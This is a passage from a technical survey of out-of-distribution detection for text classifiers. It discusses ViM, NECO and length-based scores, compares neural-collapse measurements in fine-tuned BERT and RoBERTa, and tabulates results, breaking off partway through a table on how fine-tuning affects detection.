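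Wang and colleagues use a much larger subspace than collapse would suggest for a task with few classes, and they did not derive the method from collapse. They call it a natural choice for the subspace to have as many dimensions as there are classes, but this is impossible for a model with 768 dimensions and the 1,000 classes of ImageNet. For such models they recommend between a third and two thirds of the model's dimensions, and they used 512 in their experiments. If a two-class text classifier used the same 512 dimensions, the residual would omit 511 directions that complete collapse leaves empty.

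ViM's image results show how the residual and the energy score complement each other. On a convolutional network trained on ImageNet, the residual alone detected pictures of textures with an AUROC of 0.977, compared with 0.811 for the energy score. On iNaturalist, a set of photographs of plants and animals, the energy score did better, with 0.845 compared with 0.768 for the residual. ViM outperformed both on each set. Its average AUROC over four sets was 0.909, compared with 0.866 for the class-wise Mahalanobis distance. But two methods without a residual outperformed ViM on iNaturalist, whose images had the smallest average residual of the four sets. On a vision transformer, ViM's average lead over the Mahalanobis distance was only 0.002.

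When Müller and Hein later normalised the embeddings, the Mahalanobis distance had an average FPR95 about 7 points lower than ViM's across their image models.

### NECO

In *NECO*, Ben Ammar, Belkhir and colleagues (2023) propose a fifth property of neural collapse, that the mean embedding of unfamiliar data becomes orthogonal to every familiar class mean as training proceeds. They trained a vision transformer and a convolutional network on CIFAR-10 and used CIFAR-100 and house numbers as the unfamiliar images. In both networks, the cosines between the unfamiliar mean and the class means approached zero.

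Their score projects an embedding onto the first principal directions of the familiar data, with projection matrix P, and divides the projected length by the full length:

NECO(h) = ‖Ph‖/‖h‖.

A low value indicates an unfamiliar input. If r is now the length of the part of h that P removes, then NECO(h) = √(1 − r²/‖h‖²) by the Pythagorean theorem. The score therefore depends only on the ratio of the residual to the length of the embedding, so doubling h doubles the residual but leaves NECO unchanged.

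Ben Ammar and colleagues prove that the mean of the unfamiliar data has a NECO score of zero when the fifth property and the first two properties of collapse hold. They note that individual unfamiliar inputs can still score higher. If half the unfamiliar texts in the worked example lie at (3, 1) and half at (−3, 1), their mean is (0, 1), which is orthogonal to the class means, but each text has a NECO score of 0.95.

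For vision transformers, NECO multiplies its ratio by the largest logit, so part of its success there comes from the logit. On one vision transformer trained on ImageNet, the average FPR95 was 33.1% for the largest logit alone and 27.5% for the product, compared with 29.5% for ViM. Liu and Qin later tested NECO on a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, with six unfamiliar datasets. NECO's average AUROC was 0.900, below 0.919 for ViM and 0.922 for the k-nearest-neighbour score. So even for images, NECO's advantage depends on the model and the data.

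Other image experiments do link collapse to better detection. *Controlling Neural Collapse Enhances Out-of-Distribution Detection and Transfer Learning* (2025) compares two layers of a small vision transformer trained on 100 ImageNet classes. The average detection error was 83.2% at the more collapsed layer and 90.9% at the other. However, the layers also differ in other ways, and both errors are high.

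### Length and proximity to the weights

The simplest score is the embedding's length ‖h‖, with short embeddings treated as unfamiliar. *Block Selection Method for Using Feature Norm in Out-of-distribution Detection* (2022) introduced a score of this kind for convolutional image networks. It was the first such score its authors knew of. They compute the norm at an intermediate block because some blocks separate familiar from unfamiliar images better than others.

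*T2FNorm* (2023) offers an explanation that does not involve collapse. Many image networks end in a ReLU, a function that replaces negative values with zero. A positive value then means that the image contains a feature the network learned from familiar images. An unfamiliar image contains fewer of these features, so more of its values are zero and its embedding is shorter.

Liu and Qin combine length with the angle between the embedding and the classifier's weights. Under collapse, a familiar embedding measured from μ_G points in the same direction as the weight vector w_c of its predicted class. Their score is

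cos(w_c, h − μ_G)·‖w_c‖ + η‖h‖₁,

and a low value indicates an unfamiliar input. The factor ‖w_c‖ allows a wider cone around the weight vectors of classes with larger weights. The L1 norm ‖h‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the coordinates, and η sets how much length counts. Because the first term compares an input with one weight vector instead of thousands of stored embeddings, the score takes about as long to compute as the softmax probability.

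Liu and Qin's score does not require complete collapse. They found that after 50 passes through the training data, familiar CIFAR-10 images were already closer to the weight vectors than images of house numbers were. Their score then had an AUROC of 0.944, compared with 0.913 for softmax probability. This early separation could matter for text classifiers, which researchers usually train only briefly.

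The length term helped when the classes formed looser clusters. On a convolutional network trained on ImageNet, it raised the average AUROC from 0.844 to 0.886, while length alone scored 0.789. On CIFAR-10, where clustering was stronger, the term made no difference. Liu and Qin chose η using images of random pixels as stand-ins for unfamiliar data. Text has no obvious equivalent, since a string of random tokens looks very different from a request that a bank does not support.

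The following table applies the scores to the worked example, with weight vectors (4, 0) and (−4, 0), zero bias and a one-dimensional principal subspace. The last column lists the points that each score rejects when its threshold is set to accept 95% of familiar texts. High values indicate unfamiliar text for the residual and ViM, and low values do for the other scores.

| Score | A = (1, 0) | B = (4, 1) | Class mean (4, 0) | Rejected |
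|---|---|---|---|---|
| Residual | 0 | 1 | 0 | B |
| Length | 1 | 4.12 | 4 | A |
| NECO | 1 | 0.97 | 1 | B |
| NECO × largest logit | 4 | 15.5 | 16 | A |
| ViM, logarithmic form | −4 | 84 | −16 | B |
| Liu and Qin, η = 0 | 4 | 3.88 | 4 | B |
| Liu and Qin, η = 0.02 | 4.02 | 3.98 | 4.08 | A and B |
| Liu and Qin, η = 0.1 | 4.10 | 4.38 | 4.40 | A |

ViM accepts A despite its small logits because A has no residual. This happens partly because there is only one residual direction. With hundreds, the residuals of familiar texts would all have similar lengths, so a text with an ordinary residual and logits as small as A's would stand out. Liu and Qin's score can reject both points, but only for some values of η.

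### Evidence from text

Podolskiy and colleagues provide the most direct evidence that the empty directions matter for text. They split the Mahalanobis distance of each CLINC150 test query into one term per principal component and plotted the terms as a heatmap, ordered by decreasing variance. With a fine-tuned RoBERTa, unsupported queries stood out from supported ones in the components after the 150th. They saw no such pattern with the frozen RoBERTa or with a convolutional text network trained on the same intents.

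Collapse predicts the break near the number of classes. If we compute the components from all familiar texts together, the first 149 should capture the differences between the class means, and the rest should have little variance. But the heatmap is only qualitative, and its description is inconsistent. In the main text, the later terms of unsupported queries are described as having higher variance, while in the caption their values are described as lower. The partial distances are firmer evidence that the later components are useful, because they worked about as well as the full distances without using the leading components.

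*Classical Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Benchmark in Text Classification Tasks* (Baran et al., 2023) tested ViM on text. It compared eight methods, each with the settings recommended in its original paper, on RoBERTa-base models fine-tuned with five random seeds per task. One classifier learned to sort news headlines into seven categories. Others learned to identify newsgroup topics, or whether a review from SST-2, IMDB or Yelp was positive. The table gives the AUROC of four of the methods on some of the dataset pairs.

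| Familiar → unfamiliar | Softmax probability | Energy | k-nearest neighbour | ViM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News → other news categories | 0.742 | 0.776 | 0.801 | 0.799 |
| News → tweets | 0.748 | 0.848 | 0.929 | 0.892 |
| News → SST-2 | 0.842 | 0.926 | 0.964 | 0.960 |
| News → IMDB | 0.966 | 0.996 | 0.998 | 0.906 |
| Computer → politics newsgroups | 0.915 | 0.963 | 0.970 | 0.986 |
| IMDB → Yelp | 0.760 | 0.749 | 0.975 | 0.984 |
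| SST-2 → Yelp | 0.757 | 0.750 | 0.878 | 0.801 |
| Yelp → IMDB | 0.795 | 0.792 | 0.847 | 0.886 |

ViM performed best on all six pairs of newsgroup topics, with AUROCs between 0.973 and 0.986. On the six pairs of review datasets, ViM and the k-nearest-neighbour score each came first three times. Both did much better than softmax probability on most of these background shifts, but the energy score did not.

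ViM performed poorly when the familiar texts were short and the unfamiliar ones long. With a classifier trained on news headlines, which average 10 words, ViM had an FPR95 of 86.5% on IMDB reviews, which average 231 words. The FPR95 was 19.6% for softmax probability and 0.2% for the k-nearest-neighbour score. Baran and colleagues suggest that ViM is sensitive to this change in length. ViM's score is the energy score plus a residual term, and energy alone had an FPR95 of 2.4%, so the residual must have added noise or made many reviews look more familiar than headlines. We cannot tell which, because the benchmark did not test the residual on its own.

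None of the methods reliably detected that a text had lost its word order. Baran and colleagues made nonsense headlines by shuffling words from the familiar categories, and on these the k-nearest-neighbour score had an AUROC of 0.676 and ViM had 0.607. A residual can reveal only differences that the network has encoded in the embedding.

The benchmark left out the Mahalanobis distance, NECO and plain length, but one of its methods, GradNorm, contains length as a factor. In its standard form, GradNorm computes the gradient, with respect to the last layer's weights, of a loss that compares the softmax output p with a probability of 1/C for each of the C classes. This gradient is (p − 1/C)hᵀ, and the sum of its absolute entries is ‖p − 1/C‖₁·‖h‖₁.

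With two classes, the first factor depends only on the top softmax probability, so any difference in ranking between GradNorm and softmax probability must come from ‖h‖₁. GradNorm had a lower AUROC than softmax probability on all six pairs of review datasets, by 0.055 to 0.144. If Baran and colleagues used the standard form, this is evidence against length as a sign of novelty in fine-tuned text models. Either the unfamiliar reviews had longer embeddings, or length varied for reasons mostly unrelated to novelty.

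Later tests on text appear scarce. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2025) uses ViM and the Mahalanobis distance as baselines for detecting queries that a question-answering system's document collection does not cover. Its own method also uses principal components, but one version ranks them by how well they separate familiar from unfamiliar queries instead of by variance. This ranking requires examples of unfamiliar queries, which ViM and NECO do not need. Most of the evidence for NECO and plain length still comes from images.

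### What normalisation does to length

The transformer architecture gives a reason to expect vector length to be less useful for detection on text. The following points come from the layer formulas, and measurements would be needed to confirm their effect on detection.

BERT and RoBERTa end every layer with layer normalisation. This operation subtracts the mean m of a vector's coordinates, divides by their standard deviation s, and applies a learned gain g_i and bias β_i to each coordinate:

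h_i = g_i·(x_i − m)/s + β_i.

Before the gain and bias, the squares of the d coordinates always add up to d. So every hidden state in RoBERTa-base has a length of √768, or about 27.7, at that point, whether or not the text is familiar. Llama uses a variant called RMSNorm, which leaves out the centring and the bias (*Understanding and Minimising Outlier Features in Neural Network Training*, 2024), but the length before the gain is still fixed.

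The gains allow the output vector's length to vary, but only with the input vector's direction. For example, in two dimensions with gains of 2 and 0.5, RMSNorm gives a vector along the first axis a length of 2.83 and one along the second a length of 0.71, regardless of their original lengths. Length can separate familiar from unfamiliar texts only if the two groups' vectors tend to lie along coordinates with different gains.

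A few coordinates may dominate the result. *Understanding and Minimising Outlier Features in Neural Network Training* measured kurtosis, which is high when a few coordinates have much larger values than the rest. In transformers with several kinds of normalisation, kurtosis peaked during training at more than 10,000 times its initial value. Dominant coordinates also affect the L1 norm in Liu and Qin's score. When the ordinary length is fixed, the L1 norm measures how evenly the values are spread. At a length of 27.7, it can range from about 28, when one coordinate has nearly all the weight, to 768, when all have the same size.

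Some classifiers add a pooling layer after the last hidden state. BERT's standard pooler applies a linear map and then tanh, which limits every coordinate to between −1 and 1. If all 768 inputs to tanh have an absolute value of 0.5, the output vector has a length of 12.8. Inputs of absolute value 2 give a length of 26.7, and inputs of absolute value 4 give 27.7. Length can therefore help detect texts that activate the pooler weakly, much as with ReLU, but it hardly distinguishes strong activation from very strong activation.

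Averaging the tokens makes length variable again, but ties it to the number of tokens. If n token vectors of length L have an average pairwise cosine of c, their mean has the squared length

L²·[1/n + (1 − 1/n)·c].

If token vectors have length L = 27.7 and pairwise cosine c = 0.1, their average has a length of about 12.1 for a 10-token headline and 8.9 for a 231-token review. A length score fitted to headlines would therefore mark the review as novel, and one fitted to reviews would mark the headline as especially familiar. A higher cosine also makes the average longer, because the token vectors point in more similar directions.

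If all embeddings have the same length, and NECO and the residual use the same subspace and origin, then √(1 − r²/‖h‖²) depends only on the residual r. NECO therefore ranks texts exactly as the residual does, unless it also uses the largest logit.

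## Do fine-tuned text classifiers actually collapse?

Fine-tuning moves text classifiers a long way towards neural collapse, but they don't fully reach it in the measurements below. The angles between class means come close to their ideal values, often within one pass through the training data. The spread within each class shrinks more slowly, and in a recent experiment with BERT it hardly shrank after the first few passes. Some of the disagreement between these results comes from how researchers measure collapse.

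### Class means in intent classifiers

Podolskiy and colleagues measured the class means of RoBERTa models fine-tuned on three intent datasets, CLINC150, ROSTD and SNIPS. SNIPS has seven intents, and they held back some of these as unfamiliar. They report the geometry for one SNIPS split. About three quarters of its data were familiar, which probably means five classes. The table compares their results with −1/(C − 1), the cosine under complete collapse with C classes.

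| Dataset | Classes | Cosine between class means | Ideal | Variation in class-mean length | Cosine of texts to their class mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLINC150 | 150 | 0 ± 0.08 | −0.007 | 1.2% | 0.96 ± 0.11 |
| ROSTD | 12 | −0.05 ± 0.13 | −0.09 | 2.0% | 0.95 ± 0.08 |
| SNIPS | probably 5 | −0.16 ± 0.12 | −0.25 | 3.4% | 0.98 ± 0.04 |

The average for CLINC150 matches the ideal to within rounding, while the other two fall short. (With four or six SNIPS classes, the ideal would be −0.33 or −0.20.) The shortfall does not show that collapse failed, because these cosines appear to be measured from the origin, whereas the ideal applies to means measured from the overall mean μ_G. If C class means have the same length ρ and an average cosine of k, then

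‖μ_G‖² = ρ²·[1/C + (1 − 1/C)k].

For class means of equal length, μ_G is at the origin only if their average cosine k is −1/(C − 1). The reported averages imply that μ_G's distance from the origin is 8% of the class means' length on CLINC150, 19% on ROSTD and 27% on SNIPS. Subtracting μ_G removes the difference between k and −1/(C − 1) whatever the model has learned, because centred means of equal length always have that average cosine.

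The average cosine therefore does not show whether the class means form a simplex frame. The variation around it is more informative, because every pair in a simplex frame has the same cosine. On CLINC150 the cosines have a standard deviation of 0.08, so the angles between intents vary by about 5° around a right angle. Random directions in 768 dimensions would also have an average cosine of 0, but with a standard deviation of only 0.036. The trained model's cosines probably vary more because related intents stay closer together than unrelated ones.

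Podolskiy and colleagues also conclude that the class means lie on a sphere, with lengths that deviate by less than 2% of its radius. This holds for CLINC150 and ROSTD but not for SNIPS. SNIPS has only five class means, too few to estimate the variation in length precisely, so its larger variation may be due to chance. Layer normalisation may explain part of the regularity. If all text embeddings have the same length, the length of a class mean is that length times the average cosine between the class's embeddings and their mean. Equally tight classes then have equally long means, whether or not the means are spread out symmetrically.

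The texts do not all sit at their class means. On CLINC150, the cosine between a text and its class mean averages 0.96, with a standard deviation of 0.11. Because no cosine can exceed 1, the distribution must have a long tail toward lower values. For example, the figures would fit a dataset in which 88% of texts point exactly along their class mean and 12% have a cosine of 0.66.

### How the angles change during fine-tuning

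Uppaal and colleagues tracked the same kind of geometry while fine-tuning RoBERTa-base for ten passes. They used 20 Newsgroups (20 topics), IMDB film reviews (two classes), and part of NewsCategory (news items sorted by subject). They report average angles, mostly from single runs.

To compare these angles with a variance-based measure, suppose that every embedding has length 1, every text lies at an angle α from its class mean, and every pair of class means is separated by an angle θ. The total variance within classes, divided by the total variance between them, is then

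Tr(S_W)/Tr(S_B) = tan²α / [(1 − 1/C)(1 − cos θ)].

The last column of the table applies this formula to the reported averages, so its values are approximate.

| Familiar texts | Model | Angle between class means | Ideal | Angle of texts to their class mean | Variance ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 Newsgroups | Frozen | 1.5° | 93.0° | 4.3° | 17 |
| 20 Newsgroups | 1 pass | 89.8° | 93.0° | 24.3° | 0.22 |
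| 20 Newsgroups | 10 passes | 92.2° | 93.0° | 14.3° | 0.07 |
| NewsCategory | Frozen | 3.1° | about 93° | 9.2° | 19 |
| NewsCategory | 1 pass | 86.4° | about 93° | 38.3° | 0.70 |
| NewsCategory | 10 passes | 92.0° | about 93° | 23.6° | 0.19 |
| IMDB | Frozen | 0.6° | 180° | 6.1° | 370 |
| IMDB | 1 pass | 87.0° | 180° | 21.8° | 0.34 |
| IMDB | 10 passes | 130.3° | 180° | 14.3° | 0.08 |

Uppaal and colleagues also report a second set of angles after one pass on 20 Newsgroups: 91.0° between class means and 19.6° between texts and their class mean. They do not explain the difference. The second set gives a variance ratio of 0.13 instead of 0.22, still about twice the value after ten passes.

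Nearly all the frozen model's embeddings point in the same direction, so its class means are even closer together than its texts are to their means. The model still looks the most collapsed if collapse is measured only by the angle between a text and its class mean. Fine-tuning at first increases both this angle and the angle between class means, which grows far more. The texts then move closer to their class means.

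The tightening continues after accuracy stops improving. On IMDB, test accuracy was 93.8% after one pass and 93.9% after ten, but the variance ratio fell from 0.34 to 0.08. This resembles the late-training pattern in image classifiers, although it took ten passes instead of hundreds. On 20 Newsgroups, the angle between texts and their class mean was still falling slightly in the tenth pass.

The same formula gives ratios of about 0.09, 0.11 and 0.04 for Podolskiy and colleagues' models on CLINC150, ROSTD and SNIPS. The two groups therefore got fairly similar results, even though they trained on different tasks. Across both sets of results, the variance within classes is about 4% to 19% of the variance between classes.

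### Why two classes are a special case

The angle between the IMDB class means depended heavily on the training objective. After one pass, it was 87° with the ordinary classification loss, 77° when Uppaal and colleagues first continued RoBERTa's pretraining on the reviews, and 136° when they added a supervised contrastive loss, which pulls texts of the same class together and pushes other texts away.

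All these angles are measured from the origin. With two balanced classes, the overall mean is the midpoint between the class means, μ_G = (μ_1 + μ_2)/2, so

μ_1 − μ_G = (μ_1 − μ_2)/2 = −(μ_2 − μ_G).

When a model has two classes with distinct means, the centred means always point in opposite directions and have equal lengths. Any such model therefore satisfies NC2 exactly, even the frozen RoBERTa, whose uncentred means are only 0.6° apart.

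The uncentred angle θ between the class means shows how large their shared component is. If the means have equal lengths, the distance from the origin to μ_G is cot(θ/2) times the distance from μ_G to either mean. With the ordinary loss, this factor falls from about 180 in the frozen model to 1.05 after one pass and 0.46 after ten. With the contrastive loss, it reaches 0.11 after ten passes, when the means are 167.6° apart.

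A large shared component does not prevent collapse, since classes can be tight and well separated anywhere in the space. With two classes, collapse depends essentially on how much the texts vary around their class means. The contrastive loss also reduced this variation much more than the ordinary loss did on IMDB. After ten passes, IMDB texts lay on average 4.2° from their class mean, which gives a variance ratio of 0.005. This is the closest to collapse of any result from the two groups, and it required a loss designed to tighten classes. On 20 Newsgroups, the contrastive loss gave a slightly wider angle than the ordinary loss, 15.6° compared with 14.3°.

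### A null result for BERT

Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025), in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, found much less evidence of collapse. They were studying why retraining only a model's last layer on held-out data can improve its accuracy on under-represented groups. They first hypothesized that the training examples had collapsed to class means dominated by the majority, so they tracked the NC1 measure, Tr(S_W S_B⁺)/C, during training.

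Their text experiments used BERT-base on two datasets. CivilComments contains online comments labelled as toxic or not, and MultiNLI contains pairs of sentences labelled by whether the first implies, contradicts or leaves open the second. On both, the measure fell during the first few passes through the training data and then stayed roughly constant. It did not approach zero even after more than three times the usual number of training steps. The values for training and held-out texts were within a factor of ten of each other.

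The same happened with image models fine-tuned to classify birds and faces. Image classifiers do collapse under other conditions, so the cause may be the training procedure, the choice of vectors to measure, or both, rather than a special property of text.

The size of the measured vectors suggests the choice matters. The vectors had 168,960 coordinates for CivilComments and 98,304 for MultiNLI, or 220 and 128 times BERT's width of 768, respectively. Hill and colleagues therefore seem to have joined the hidden states of all tokens into one long vector. The image features also fit this reading, because their size matches the network's output before it averages over positions.

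A BERT classifier normally uses only the first token's hidden state, so training doesn't directly push the other tokens' states to collapse. Suppose the first token has class means at −1 and +1 along one coordinate, with a variance of 0.01 within each class. NC1 is then 0.01/2 = 0.005. Now add a second token with class means at −0.5 and +0.5 and a variance of 1 within each class. If the two tokens vary independently within classes, NC1 for the joined vector is 0.083, more than 16 times as high. So NC1 for the joined vector could level off while the vector that the classifier uses continued to collapse.

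The estimates are also noisy. An exact calculation for CivilComments would have needed about 425 GiB of memory, so Hill and colleagues estimated the trace using three random vectors for each text measurement. They expect the relative error to be small in high dimensions, but this assumes many directions contribute to the trace, and with two classes S_B has only one non-zero direction. In that case, their variance formula gives a standard error of at least 82% of the true value for a single estimate, and averaging over three training runs lowers this to about 47%. Errors of this size could hide a drop of a third, but a hundredfold drop would still be visible.

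The experiment is fairly good evidence that BERT's token vectors as a whole did not collapse, but weaker evidence about the single embedding a detector would use.

### How angles and covariances can disagree

Average angles and NC1 can lead to different conclusions about the same embeddings. NC1 divides the variance within classes by the variance between them, separately for each direction that the class means span. If two classes are almost identical, the variance between classes is small along the direction that separates their means, and dividing by it produces a large value. One such pair barely changes the average angle over all pairs.

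Suppose that 150 class means have equal lengths and are all at right angles to each other, except for one pair with a cosine of 0.99. That pair raises the average cosine over all 11,175 pairs by less than 0.0001. But it raises NC1 by about two thirds if texts vary equally in all directions within their classes. A dataset with many closely related intents could therefore look collapsed by its average cosine but far from collapsed by NC1.

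Length has a similar effect. Two embeddings in the same class that lie on the same ray from the origin have an angle of zero between them even if one is twice as long as the other, but NC1 counts the difference as within-class variance. A component shared by all embeddings also makes the uncentred angles small, but has no effect on S_W or S_B. Wu and Papyan raise this issue about an earlier study in which the ratio of within-class to between-class covariance for word embeddings increased with depth. The increase seemed to contradict collapse, but the study had not subtracted the overall mean.

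The measures can also disagree in the opposite direction, because angles and the total variance ratio reflect variation outside the span of the class means and NC1 does not. That variation affects any detector that uses the whole covariance matrix or the subspace residual.

### Label noise and unseen texts

Label noise limits how small the measures can become. A two-class model might place every text exactly at −1 or +1 according to its true class, while 5% of the labels in each class are wrong. The mean of the texts labelled as the second class is then 0.9 instead of 1, and the variance within each labelled class is 0.19. NC1 is 0.19/0.81/2, or about 0.12, even though the true classes have collapsed completely.

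A model that trains long enough to memorise wrong labels can move the mislabelled texts to the means of their labelled classes. But Wu and Papyan cite evidence that memorising noisy labels tends to degrade collapse. Overlapping categories may have a similar effect. NewsCategory contains both "Arts" and "Arts & Culture", and Uppaal and colleagues put such similar classes in the same part when they divided the dataset into familiar and unfamiliar parts. That may be why familiar NewsCategory texts ended 23.6° from their class means, compared with 14.3° on 20 Newsgroups.

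Classification errors similarly limit how low NC1 can be on unseen texts. If a two-class model misclassifies 6% of test texts and places them at the wrong class mean, NC1 on the test set is about 0.15, even if every other text lies exactly at its own class mean. This minimum is lower if the misclassified texts lie near the decision boundary.

This helps to interpret the average angle of 4.2° that Uppaal and colleagues report for IMDB with the contrastive loss. That model misclassified 6.2% of test reviews. If the boundary lies halfway between the class means, each misclassified review is at least 84° from its own class mean, so these reviews alone would make the average angle on test data at least 5.2°. The 4.2° was therefore almost certainly measured on training texts. The familiar texts that a deployed detector receives would be more spread out than that.

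### Effects of the optimizer

The usual optimizer for fine-tuning may also affect whether a model collapses. Adam scales each weight's update according to the sizes of that weight's recent gradients. Weight decay shrinks all weights towards zero. Adam's original form adds the decay term to the gradient before rescaling the update (coupled decay), while the AdamW variant, which Hill and colleagues used, shrinks the weights directly (decoupled decay).

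Zhao, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizer Choice Matters for the Emergence of Neural Collapse*, compared these optimizers with stochastic gradient descent (SGD) in about 3,900 training runs, using two convolutional networks and three image datasets. Preliminary results for vision transformers largely agreed, but the study did not include text classifiers. In one typical comparison, the final NC1 was 0.05 for SGD, 0.04 for Adam and 0.20 for AdamW.

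In their explanation, the last layer's weight vectors, one per class, must add up to zero if NC2 and NC3 both hold, because the centred class means add up to zero. For a training example with embedding h, the gradient for class c's weight vector is (p_c − y_c)h, where p_c is the predicted probability and y_c is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. These gradients add up to zero across the classes because the values p_c − y_c do, so under SGD only weight decay changes the sum of the weight vectors, shrinking it towards zero.

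Rescaling can break the balance. With three classes, the values might be −0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, which sum to 0. An optimizer that keeps only their signs uses −1, 1 and 1, which sum to 1. Zhao and colleagues analyse this optimizer as a simplified version of Adam, with the embeddings fixed at the ideal frame. For C classes and decay strength λ, they prove that the squared size of the sum approaches (C − 2)²/λ² under decoupled decay. Under coupled decay, the sum can return to zero if the learning rate falls suitably.

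The obstacle disappears when C = 2, because the signs −1 and 1 cancel. The same holds for AdamW itself, because the gradients for the two weight vectors are exact opposites and AdamW rescales them equally. The obstacle therefore cannot explain why Hill and colleagues found no collapse on CivilComments, which has two classes. It could apply to MultiNLI, which has three, and to intent classifiers, which have many more.

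A simpler explanation is that weight decay had almost no effect in the BERT runs. Zhao and colleagues found that a model needs weight decay to approach collapse in a realistic training time. Hill and colleagues used a decay strength of 0.0001 and a learning rate that started at 0.00001. At those settings, decay alone would shrink the weights by less than 0.02% over 20 passes through the 269,038 comments in batches of 32. In an image classifier, decay alone would shrink the weights by about 70% over 200 passes with a learning rate of 0.0679 and a decay strength of 0.0005, both among the values that Zhao and colleagues tried for SGD. Training the same text classifier with several decay strengths would test this explanation.

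Parts of collapse can still occur with AdamW. In the AdamW run whose weights aligned best with the class means, NC1 fell to 0.01, as low as with any other optimizer, and the means came very close to a simplex frame. But the weights were still about three times as far from alignment with the class means as in the best Adam run. The Mahalanobis and nearest-neighbour scores do not use the classifier's weights, so this misalignment should affect them less than it affects scores such as ViM or Liu and Qin's.

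Zhao and colleagues also point out that no finite run reaches zero, so there is no fixed threshold for collapse. They compare each value with the one at the start of training and with the lowest value in any run. The RoBERTa model on 20 Newsgroups does well by the first comparison, since its variance ratio fell by 99.6% over ten passes, about as much as NC1 fell with Adam in the image runs. But a language model hardly separates the task's classes before fine-tuning, so almost any successful fine-tuning will produce a large relative fall.

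### Collapse in next-token prediction

In next-token pretraining, each vocabulary item is a class, and a context's embedding belongs to the class of the token that follows it. To study this setting, Wu and Papyan trained models of up to 205 million parameters on TinyStories, a collection of simple stories written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They varied the width from 64 to 1,024 dimensions, the depth from 1 to 12 layers, and the training from 1 to 10 passes over the data.

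More than half the sequences in TinyStories begin with "Once upon a time", and about three quarters of those continue with a comma. The model must give this opening the same embedding whichever token comes next. Complete collapse is therefore impossible, because it would require that one embedding to equal the separate means of two classes.

The number of tokens also rules out a simplex frame, in which the cosines between class means would be almost zero. With 29,233 means, the root-mean-square cosine must be at least 0.031 in 1,024 dimensions and at least 0.125 in 64. Wu and Papyan therefore tested for a weaker pattern, in which the means spread evenly over a sphere. Larger and longer-trained models came closer to it. The alignment between the classifier's weights and the class means became more uniform across tokens, but not closer.

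The spread within classes also fell with model size and training, but part of this trend may come from how the spread was measured. Wu and Papyan divided the variance within each pair of classes by the squared distance between their means, then divided by the squared distance again to give more weight to pairs that are easily confused. The second division makes the result depend on the length of the embeddings. If layer normalisation gives each embedding a length of √d, as it does before the learned gains are applied, widening a model from 64 to 1,024 dimensions without changing the relative geometry multiplies squared distances by 16 and divides the measure by 16.

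This problem matters less when comparing models of the same width. Wu and Papyan also trained models that differed only in random seed, and the more collapsed ones still tended to predict unseen text better. They suggest that collapse may contribute to generalisation, although a correlation across seeds cannot establish this.

Collapse in pretraining has different implications for detection than collapse in fine-tuning. Next-token training groups contexts by the word that comes next, so it can bring together texts on unrelated subjects. A question about a bank balance and one about a football score may both end with a question mark and lead to similar predictions. Any such grouping is already present in a frozen generative model, which has not been trained on any labels from the bank's task.

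## Does fine-tuning make detection better or worse?

In tests on BERT and RoBERTa, fine-tuning usually improves detection when the unfamiliar texts come from the same source as the familiar ones but belong to a new class, and usually worsens it when they come from a different source. Podolskiy and colleagues favour fine-tuning and Uppaal and colleagues question it, but the two groups drew most of their evidence from different kinds of unfamiliar text.

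### Gains on intent data

Podolskiy and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa on CLINC150, ROSTD and SNIPS and averaged every result over ten runs. The unsupported queries in CLINC150 are requests a user might make to the same assistant. Those in ROSTD are mostly subjective, vague or emotional remarks, and those in SNIPS belong to intents held back from training. All three datasets therefore test mainly near shifts. The table gives the AUROC of each method and its variation. The convolutional network in the last column was trained on the same intents but started from fixed word vectors instead of a pretrained language model.

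| Familiar dataset | RoBERTa, softmax probability | RoBERTa, Mahalanobis | Convolutional network, Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLINC150 | 0.971 ± 0.006 | 0.984 ± 0.001 | 0.952 ± 0.002 |
| ROSTD, 12 classes | 0.993 ± 0.002 | 0.998 ± 0.001 | 0.981 ± 0.002 |
| ROSTD, 3 classes | 0.992 ± 0.005 | 0.998 ± 0.001 | 0.990 ± 0.002 |
| SNIPS | 0.953 ± 0.028 | 0.976 ± 0.019 | 0.871 ± 0.094 |

RoBERTa with the Mahalanobis distance did best on every dataset. Podolskiy and colleagues credit fine-tuning, which they say reshapes the embedding space in a way that suits the distance. Training on labels alone does not seem to be enough, because the distance worked much less well with the convolutional network. On SNIPS, that network's distance score did worse than its softmax probability, which had an AUROC of 0.937.

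However, every model in the table had already been fine-tuned on the intents, so the rise from 0.971 to 0.984 on CLINC150 shows the benefit of a better scoring method, not of fine-tuning. Podolskiy and colleagues compare fine-tuned and frozen RoBERTa only in their heatmap of distance terms. Ren and colleagues report that fine-tuning BERT, a related model, raised its AUROC on CLINC150 from 0.755 to 0.979.

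Most of the remaining errors involved closely related requests. For example, CLINC150 has an intent for sending text messages, and the detector wrongly accepted "read my friend's text message" as familiar. Results on SNIPS varied widely depending on which intents were held back. Detection was much harder when an unfamiliar intent, such as searching for creative works, closely resembled a familiar one, such as searching for film screenings.

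### Losses on text from other sources

Uppaal and colleagues directly compared frozen and fine-tuned versions of RoBERTa-base, using the first token's hidden state as the embedding. They fine-tuned for ten passes with each of the three objectives from their angle measurements: ordinary cross-entropy, cross-entropy after three passes of continued pretraining (task-adaptive), and cross-entropy plus the contrastive loss. The table lists the FPR95 of the class-wise Mahalanobis distance on their eight far shifts. RTE, like MNLI, consists of sentence pairs labelled by whether one implies the other, and Multi30K consists of image captions.

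| Familiar → unfamiliar | Frozen | Cross-entropy | Task-adaptive | Contrastive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 Newsgroups → SST-2 | 0% | 8.7% | 8.8% | 9.4% |
| 20 Newsgroups → MNLI | 0% | 16.6% | 17.5% | 15.6% |
| 20 Newsgroups → RTE | 0% | 28.5% | 35.2% | 24.8% |
| 20 Newsgroups → IMDB | 1.2% | 20.6% | 15.9% | 15.0% |
| 20 Newsgroups → Multi30K | 0% | 17.5% | 16.7% | 20.1% |
| 20 Newsgroups → NewsCategory | 0% | 23.4% | 24.3% | 21.9% |
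| 20 Newsgroups → CLINC150 | 0% | 18.9% | 21.3% | 23.0% |
| IMDB → SST-2 | 0.4% | 61.8% | 68.3% | 80.0% |

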